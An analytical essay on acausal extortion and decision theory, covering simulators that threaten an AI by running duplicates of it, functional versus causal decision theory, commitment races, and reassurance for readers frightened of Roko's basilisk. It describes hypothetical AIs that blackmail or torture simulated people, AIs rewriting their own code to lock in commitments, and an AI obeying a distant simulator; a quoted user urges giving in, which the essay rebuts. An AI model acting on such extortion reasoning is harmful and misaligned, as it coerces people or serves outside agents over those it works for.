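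In larger games, the best policy may be too hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 problems for their 2026 paper, including some in which people test an AI in simulations that it can't tell from the real world. Finding the best advance policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly in every case, and a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny examples. Causal equilibria were much easier to compute, but they can be far from the best, as the driver example shows.

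### Beliefs about being someone similar

Oesterheld and Conitzer's results apply to exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal decision theorist can extend these results to things that only resemble her, by treating each as if it contained a simulation of her. They begin with a predictor in Newcomb's problem that is right 75% of the time. One can picture it as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates her and fills the box according to the simulation's choice. If she uses thirding, she has a credence of one third that she is the simulation.

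The same method works when the hostage is an imperfect copy. Suppose a single hostage obeys 75% of the time if the original obeys and 25% of the time if it refuses. The target can imagine a fair coin toss in which tails makes the hostage an exact copy and heads makes it choose at random. Under thirding, the target's credence in being the hostage is one third, so it should obey if h/3 > 2c/3, or h > 2c. An evidential decision theorist who was sure of being the original and cared about the hostage as much as itself would reach the same threshold, since d, the difference between 75% and 25%, is one half.

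Real dependence can be more complicated, as in another example from Cooper and colleagues. Two sisters, Dorothea and Theodora, have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. The police put Theodora to sleep and wake her twice to ask for her decision. The second time, she doesn't remember the first, and she counts as loyal only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both sisters are loyal, 5 if only Theodora is, 2 if neither is, and 0 if only Dorothea is.

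Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does but is less decisive. In the paper, she runs three simulations of Dorothea each time she wakes, then, with a probability of five in six, does what most of them do. There are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea should have a credence of six in seven that she is one of Theodora's simulations. A causal decision theorist with these beliefs has three equilibria: never staying silent, staying silent about 36% of the time, and staying silent about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best one in advance and is worth about 2.19. Never staying silent is worth 2.08, and the 36% policy, at about 1.68, is the worst of all possible policies.

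It is questionable whether Dorothea should believe this, since she can see that she isn't Theodora, just as a target in a blue hat can see that it isn't a hostage in a red one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, but someone who thinks that beliefs should follow the evidence may regard the six-in-seven figure as a device for getting the right choice. The method also requires the other's behaviour to change smoothly as the agent's policy changes. It would fail if a hostage would obey only when the target was certain to obey, and would refuse even when the target's probability of obeying was 99.9%. The paper shows that in some cases with such sudden jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can always reconcile causal decision theory with the best advance policy.

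### Whose losses count in advance?

These results also assume that every instance of the agent tries to maximise the same payoff. That is true of the driver, who wants the best payoff from one journey, and of a target that cares about its duplicates as much as itself. It isn't true of a selfish target, because the original cares only about avoiding the loss of c, while each duplicate cares only about avoiding h.

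A selfish target can therefore want to refuse before a threat arrives and to surrender after it arrives. On the day before the Philosophy Defense Force makes Dup, Dr. Evil knows who he is. If he could bind himself to refuse its demands, he would lose nothing, because only Dup would suffer. After he reads the letter, he no longer knows whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, and he should surrender under both causal and evidential decision theory if h is greater than c.

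The answer changes if he judges the policy as if he didn't yet know whether he would be Dr. Evil or Dup. Even a selfish man would then choose to surrender if h were greater than c. So which policy is best in advance depends on what he knows when he chooses it. Cooper and colleagues mention a similar difficulty for causal decision theorists in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examined the participant's DNA at birth, any policy she chose later would still be to take both boxes.

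Whether Dr. Evil could gain by resolving in advance to refuse depends partly on whether the PDF would still threaten him. If it did, Dup would seem to remember making the resolution, although only Dr. Evil had made it. If Dup kept it, he would be the one tortured.

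## Does refusing to give in remove the reason to threaten?

The PDF threatened Dr. Evil because it expected him to surrender. If it had expected him to ignore the letter, it would have gained nothing by building a second battlestation and torturing the man inside. So perhaps an agent can protect itself and its duplicates by being the kind that never gives in.

### When a threat is worth making

Suppose the simulator predicts the target's policy, meaning what the target would do if it came to suspect a threat, and then decides whether to run duplicates. Running them costs the simulator k. It gains g if the original obeys, and it thinks the chance of this is r. If the original would never do as the simulator wished without the threat, the simulator expects to gain r·g − k by running the duplicates. That is more than zero only if

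r > k/g.

If g is 100 and k is 1, the threat is worth making whenever the chance of obedience is above 1%. Even if the target refuses 95% of the time, the simulator expects a net gain of 5 − 1 = 4. Threats that take few resources are therefore the hardest to deter. If control of Earth's future were worth a million times as much as the resources used for the duplicates, the target would have to refuse with a probability of more than 99.9999% to deter the threat.

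The simulator may also be unable to tell one target from another. Suppose it can only guess that the AI on Earth is one of 1,000 equally likely kinds, 20 of which would obey. Then r is 2%, so the simulator runs duplicates of all 1,000 kinds. Duplicates of the 980 kinds that would never give in suffer because of the 20 that would. The threat would stop being worthwhile to the simulator only if at least half of those 20 refused as well.

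The effect of refusing also depends on when the simulator learns of it. If the simulator discovers the target's policy by running a million duplicates, it has already run them by the time it learns that they all refuse. Refusal can prevent this only if the simulator predicts the policy with less computation, for instance with a proof or a single trial copy. If an exact trial copy refuses, the simulator knows that the other 999,999 would refuse too and can avoid running them.

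### Why the simulator would rather bluff

The simulator needs the original to believe in the duplicates, but the duplicates themselves are an expense. With g at 100 and k at 1, the simulator's payoffs are:

| | The original obeys | The original refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The simulator runs duplicates | 99 | −1 |
| The simulator runs none | 100 | 0 |

The simulator is better off by 1 if it runs no simulations, whatever the original does, just as Ann was better off with a long shower whatever Beth did. Yudkowsky made this point about Roko's AI in a 2014 statement, which *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes. A blackmailing AI would much prefer that people believe in the punishment without it spending any resources to carry it out. People would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to rule out a bluff.

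Carrying out the punishment is just as unprofitable, because once a duplicate has refused, harming it uses up resources and can't change what the original does. A kidnapper might harm a hostage to frighten the next family, but nobody on Earth will hear what a distant simulator did to its duplicates. Yudkowsky didn't think this settled the matter, because a decision theory under which twins should cooperate might also imply that a blackmailer should carry out the threat.

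A simulator might therefore bind itself to a policy of punishing refusers. Suppose it gains 100 from each of the 20 kinds of AI that obey, loses 1 by running duplicates of each of the 1,000 kinds, and loses another 0.5 by punishing each of the 980 that refuse. Across all 1,000 kinds, the policy gains 2,000 − 1,000 − 490 = 510. Each punishment is a loss when the simulator carries it out, but if the 20 could predict that it wouldn't punish refusers, they would stop obeying. The policy is worthwhile only because the simulator can't tell which kinds will obey. If it could, it would threaten just those 20, gain 1,980, and never have to punish anyone.

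One reader of Yudkowsky's statement asked why an AI couldn't reason that torture is worthwhile because it slightly raises the chance of cooperation. It could, but only if people's fear depends on whether the torture really happens. If they would fear a bluffing AI just as much, the torture wouldn't make them any more likely to cooperate.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) claims that bluffing is impossible in acausal bargaining because many others observe an agent's thoughts and act on what they observe. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo have different targets in mind. If the target can follow the simulator's reasoning in detail, it will notice a bluff, so the simulator has to create real duplicates. A human can't follow that reasoning, so the simulator gains nothing by creating them. A human who understands this has little reason to believe the duplicates exist.

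### Refusing with the letter in your hand

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some agents should refuse a blackmailer even after her letter arrives. In their example, the blackmailer has a secret that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1 million, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim's choice perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. The program then notifies the victim by letter.

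Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer knows this, so she starts the program. Both kinds of agent would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

A functional decision theorist needs no such device. She compares what would happen if her decision procedure told her to pay on receiving a letter with what would happen if it told her to refuse. If it told her to pay, she would almost certainly receive the letter and lose $1,000. If it told her to refuse, the blackmailer would foresee this and almost certainly never send one. She therefore refuses, even if she is already holding the letter.

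If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, refusing has a cost. Suppose she wrongly sends a letter to 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that a policy of paying costs, so a functional decision theorist still refuses. If the error rate rises above 0.1%, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of a rate at which she would pay, but the average loss would then be only $110, so they probably meant 0.11%.)

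The same comparison applies to a simulator's hostages. Suppose a target would lose 1 unit by obeying, and it cares as much about each of its 1,000 duplicates as about itself. If each duplicate would suffer a harm of 20 units, the target loses 20,000 units by refusing whenever a simulator threatens it anyway. It should refuse only if the chance of such a threat is less than one in 20,000.

The victim of the letter knows how the blackmailer makes her decision, but functional decision theory doesn't explain how to find this out. The agent has to start with a description of what depends on its decision procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares call working that out from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory. TOM, the AI that suspects EGBERT of simulating it, would have to guess whether EGBERT's choice depends on TOM's policy at all.

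Evidential decision theorists can lose money to a blackmailer who makes no threat. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest predictor writes that it has sent her the letter because either she has no termites and will pay it $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. Given the letter, paying would be evidence that she has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But paying doesn't remove any termites, and being someone who pays only means that she gets such letters when her house is sound and loses $1,000 each time. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay.

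### Can refusing be irrational once the threat has arrived?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls this advice to refuse "insane". Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep it for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Someone who refuses may be less likely to face the demand, but you are already facing it, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He assumes the blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay, so even a firm refuser could receive the demand. He also assumes you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't earn you a useful reputation. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

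A reader replied in 2022 that under functional decision theory, you should pay if the demand is small enough. For example, if ruin means losing $1 million, you should refuse a demand for $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million people who would refuse. Schwarz answered that such a blackmailer is still possible, and that under the theory her victim should accept ruin to save $1. He is right, but intuitions about ordinary blackmail may not be reliable for a blackmailer who makes so few mistakes.

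The LessWrong user dxu objected that Schwarz assumes the person reading the demand is real. According to dxu, the reader might be a hypothetical version of the victim who exists only in the blackmailer's prediction, and the decision whether to pay determines whether the reader is real or hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice.

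If the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them, dxu's suggestion could be literally true. A perfect predictor would never send a real letter to someone who was certain to refuse, so if such a person read one, they could conclude that they were the simulation. They could then refuse without fear, since the real victim would be safe. But a distant simulator harms the simulated version, so the stronger the target's reasons for thinking that it is only part of a prediction, the more it has to fear.

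Schwarz's objection is strongest for Dr. Evil, who has received a letter from people who never lie. An isolated target has received no message, so it doesn't know whether anyone is threatening it and can't say that it is already facing blackmail. A selfish causal decision theorist in this position will still reason that its choice now doesn't affect whether duplicates exist, and will weigh its chance of being one against what it would lose by obeying. But it is comparing two risks, whereas Schwarz's victim faces certain ruin if he refuses.

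Another way to design agents that resist blackmail, Schwarz suggests, is to change what they care about. In his example, Stormy demands hush money from Donald. Suppose Donald would lose 100 from exposure and 10 from paying. He pays, and Stormy knows he will. If Donald is so proud that submitting would feel like a further loss of more than 90, he should refuse according to causal decision theory, and Stormy has no reason to ask. The reader who wrote in 2022 objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy. Pride also protects Donald only if it is strong enough for the threat. If he would lose 1,000 from exposure, a pride worth 91 wouldn't stop him from paying. The policy of refusing has a similar weakness when predictors make mistakes, because each mistake does more damage when the threatened harm is greater.

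Schwarz also questions the claim that functional decision theorists do better overall. They do much worse than causal decision theorists when both face the same demand, and better only if one counts the demands they never receive, as an engineer building an agent might reasonably do. But Schwarz points out that vengeful causal decision theorists rarely face blackmail either. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others.

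### If the simulator commits first

Kokotajlo's post is mainly about agents he calls consequentialists, who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and wouldn't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, a consequentialist in the other car will swerve, because the first driver no longer can.

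A simulator could do something similar by committing to punish refusers before it works out whether its targets would refuse. A target that then deduces this can't change it, and may decide to obey. But if the target has already committed to refusing, the simulator will find that it can't change that, and it has no reason to run any duplicates. If each commits without knowing that the other has, the duplicates suffer and nobody gains.

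Isolated parties can race in this way even though neither can see the other move. Kokotajlo says that who moves "first" depends on how much each agent has worked out about the others when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that learns of someone else's commitment before making its own has in effect moved second. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit before thinking for long, when they are most likely to commit to something stupid. He imagines two AIs that each change their own code to resist and punish bullies. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet years later they are locked into all-out war.

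Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments will get into such races. Suppose he and another person can share $10 if they agree how to divide it, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person has committed to accepting no less than $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below five in six. Demanding $6 then earns the other person slightly less than $5 on average, however early they commit. A simulator that threatens to harm hostages isn't entitled to anything, so a target following the same principle would obey with a probability below k/g, which was 1% in the first example.

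But just as the target can refuse regardless of what the simulator has committed to, so that simulators have no reason to threaten it, the simulator can punish refusal regardless of what the target has committed to, so that targets have no reason to refuse. The target loses nothing by being committed to refusing if nobody makes threats, while the simulator has to use resources to run duplicates every time it meets a target that won't give in. This should make stubborn simulators rarer, but it doesn't help the duplicates made by one that exists.

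Yudkowsky has said he was describing what a solution must look like, and that he can't derive one from first principles. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Kokotajlo expects truly rational agents to handle these situations well, but isn't confident that the first powerful AIs will be rational in that way. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni also expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

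In April 2025 the LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a simple defence: not simulating the other side until you have made your own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might at least prevent a disaster when both sides race to commit and their demands overlap slightly.

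### Simulators that punish anyway, and targets that waver

Some simulators might harm their duplicates whether the target obeys or refuses, out of cruelty or because of a badly worded commitment, so refusing would not deter them. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. In their version, Death has predicted where he will be, and fleeing to Aleppo would cost him $1,000. They conclude that he should stay and save the money, since he will die either way. Similarly, a target facing a simulator that always punishes should save itself the trouble of building the machine.

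A simulator that enjoys punishing refusers, and punishes no one else, is more dangerous. It doesn't need to gain anything on Earth, so a target can't deter it by being certain to refuse. Each duplicate that obeys also escapes harm. Under functional decision theory, a target should give in if such simulators are likely enough and the target cares enough about the duplicates. But to act on this, the target would have to know what the simulator wants and think a simulator that enjoys punishing refusal is likelier than one that enjoys punishing obedience.

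Refusal also fails to deter if the target can't be relied on to refuse. The simulator predicts what the target will do when frightened, which may differ from what it resolved when calm. If someone decides to ignore all such threats but has a 3% chance of giving in, a simulator that needs only a 1% chance of success still has a reason to threaten them. Kokotajlo notes that an AI could make drastic commitments by altering its code, but that people find this much harder. When he first heard of updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they learned anything about their situation, he resolved to become one, but he couldn't bind himself to it and is now glad of that.

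The same weakness may protect people. A reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* pointed out that understanding a decision theory, even deeply, is different from implementing it. Someone who has read about functional decision theory still decides by habit, mood and argument. A simulator that reasoned about an ideal functional decision theorist would learn little about what this person will do.

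### What people tell frightened readers

About once a month, a new user tells LessWrong's moderators that they are frightened of Roko's AI or something like it. Raemon wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* for these users. An explanation rarely satisfies them, because they think of a special case it doesn't cover and start worrying again.

Raemon is confident that such threats don't work on humans, partly because Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody on Earth knows enough to set themselves up for blackmail by a future AI, even if they tried. Two AIs might manage to trust each other if they knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate. A person would have to go to similar lengths just to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. Yudkowsky said he knew of other obstacles but wouldn't describe them, in case somebody found a way around them.

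Raemon adds that making a specific deal with an AI would mean simulating it in great detail, which might take a brain the size of a planet, and that vaguely imagining a future AI isn't enough. Worrying doesn't help even if thinking about these threats is dangerous, because it means thinking about them more, and it is unnecessary if they aren't dangerous to think about. Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and live ordinary lives without fearing it.

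Raemon's practical suggestions include sleep, exercise, seeing a therapist, or asking a friend for one or two serious conversations with the aim of moving on. Raemon admits these are guesses, having never seen anyone who was very worried stop worrying. One reader, who had been thinking about the subject for about ten months, was a little more frightened after learning from Critch that distant minds might reason about each other without running simulations.

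The reassurance from human ignorance may also be temporary. Another reader agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried that advanced AIs, once they exist, might know enough about one another to make real threats.

### Are extortionists rare?

The sceptic who doubted that a famous AI is a natural focal point also thought that the agents most prone to extortion are probably a small minority in the universe. Carrying out threats leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, so most advanced agents might share a norm against making them. Giving in to the few extortionists would encourage others to make threats. The sceptic concluded that people would probably suffer least by not acting on any particular threat they can imagine. Agents who like people also benefit just from simulating them, while extortionists would rather use the resources for something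 else, so friendly agents might run most simulations of us.

The sceptic offered this as an intuition, and the argument needs more than extortionists being a minority of simulators. If 1% of simulators were extortionists, but each ran 1,000 times as many duplicates as a friendly simulator, extortionists would run about ten of every eleven duplicates. The argument therefore depends on extortionists having little reason to run so many, which in turn depends on how often targets obey.

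LessWrong users agree that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans, but they give different reasons. In April 2026 one user argued that none of these reasons is conclusive. That is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on the consensus alone, but disagreement about why an argument fails isn't evidence that it succeeds.

The user replied to Yudkowsky that a person needs to understand only the small part of a superintelligence's reasoning that determines whether it tortures people. This part might be simple enough for a human to follow. But working out which question the AI will ask itself doesn't tell us how it will answer. The user accepted that the AI might run through the argument for torture in an isolated part of its mind and then discard it, in which case a human who found the argument convincing would have been mistaken. Yudkowsky argues that humans can't tell whether this will happen.

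The user also suggested that an AI could save resources by torturing people in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of possible universes. Carrying out the threat in one universe in a thousand would take a thousandth of the resources, but it would also cut the target's expected harm by a factor of a thousand, making the threat less frightening. The user feared that a norm against extortion might protect only minds sophisticated enough to take part in acausal bargaining, just as humans leave other animals out of their agreements. This is a reasonable doubt about the norm, but it doesn't give an AI any reason to threaten people who won't obey.

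The user concluded that someone already deeply caught up in the argument should give in and help bring about advanced AI sooner, even if they think the threat has only a 0.1% chance of being real. This doesn't follow, because the user gives no figure for the chance that a rival AI would punish the same act. Each person who gives in also raises r, which strengthens the reason to threaten everyone the simulator can't tell apart from that person.
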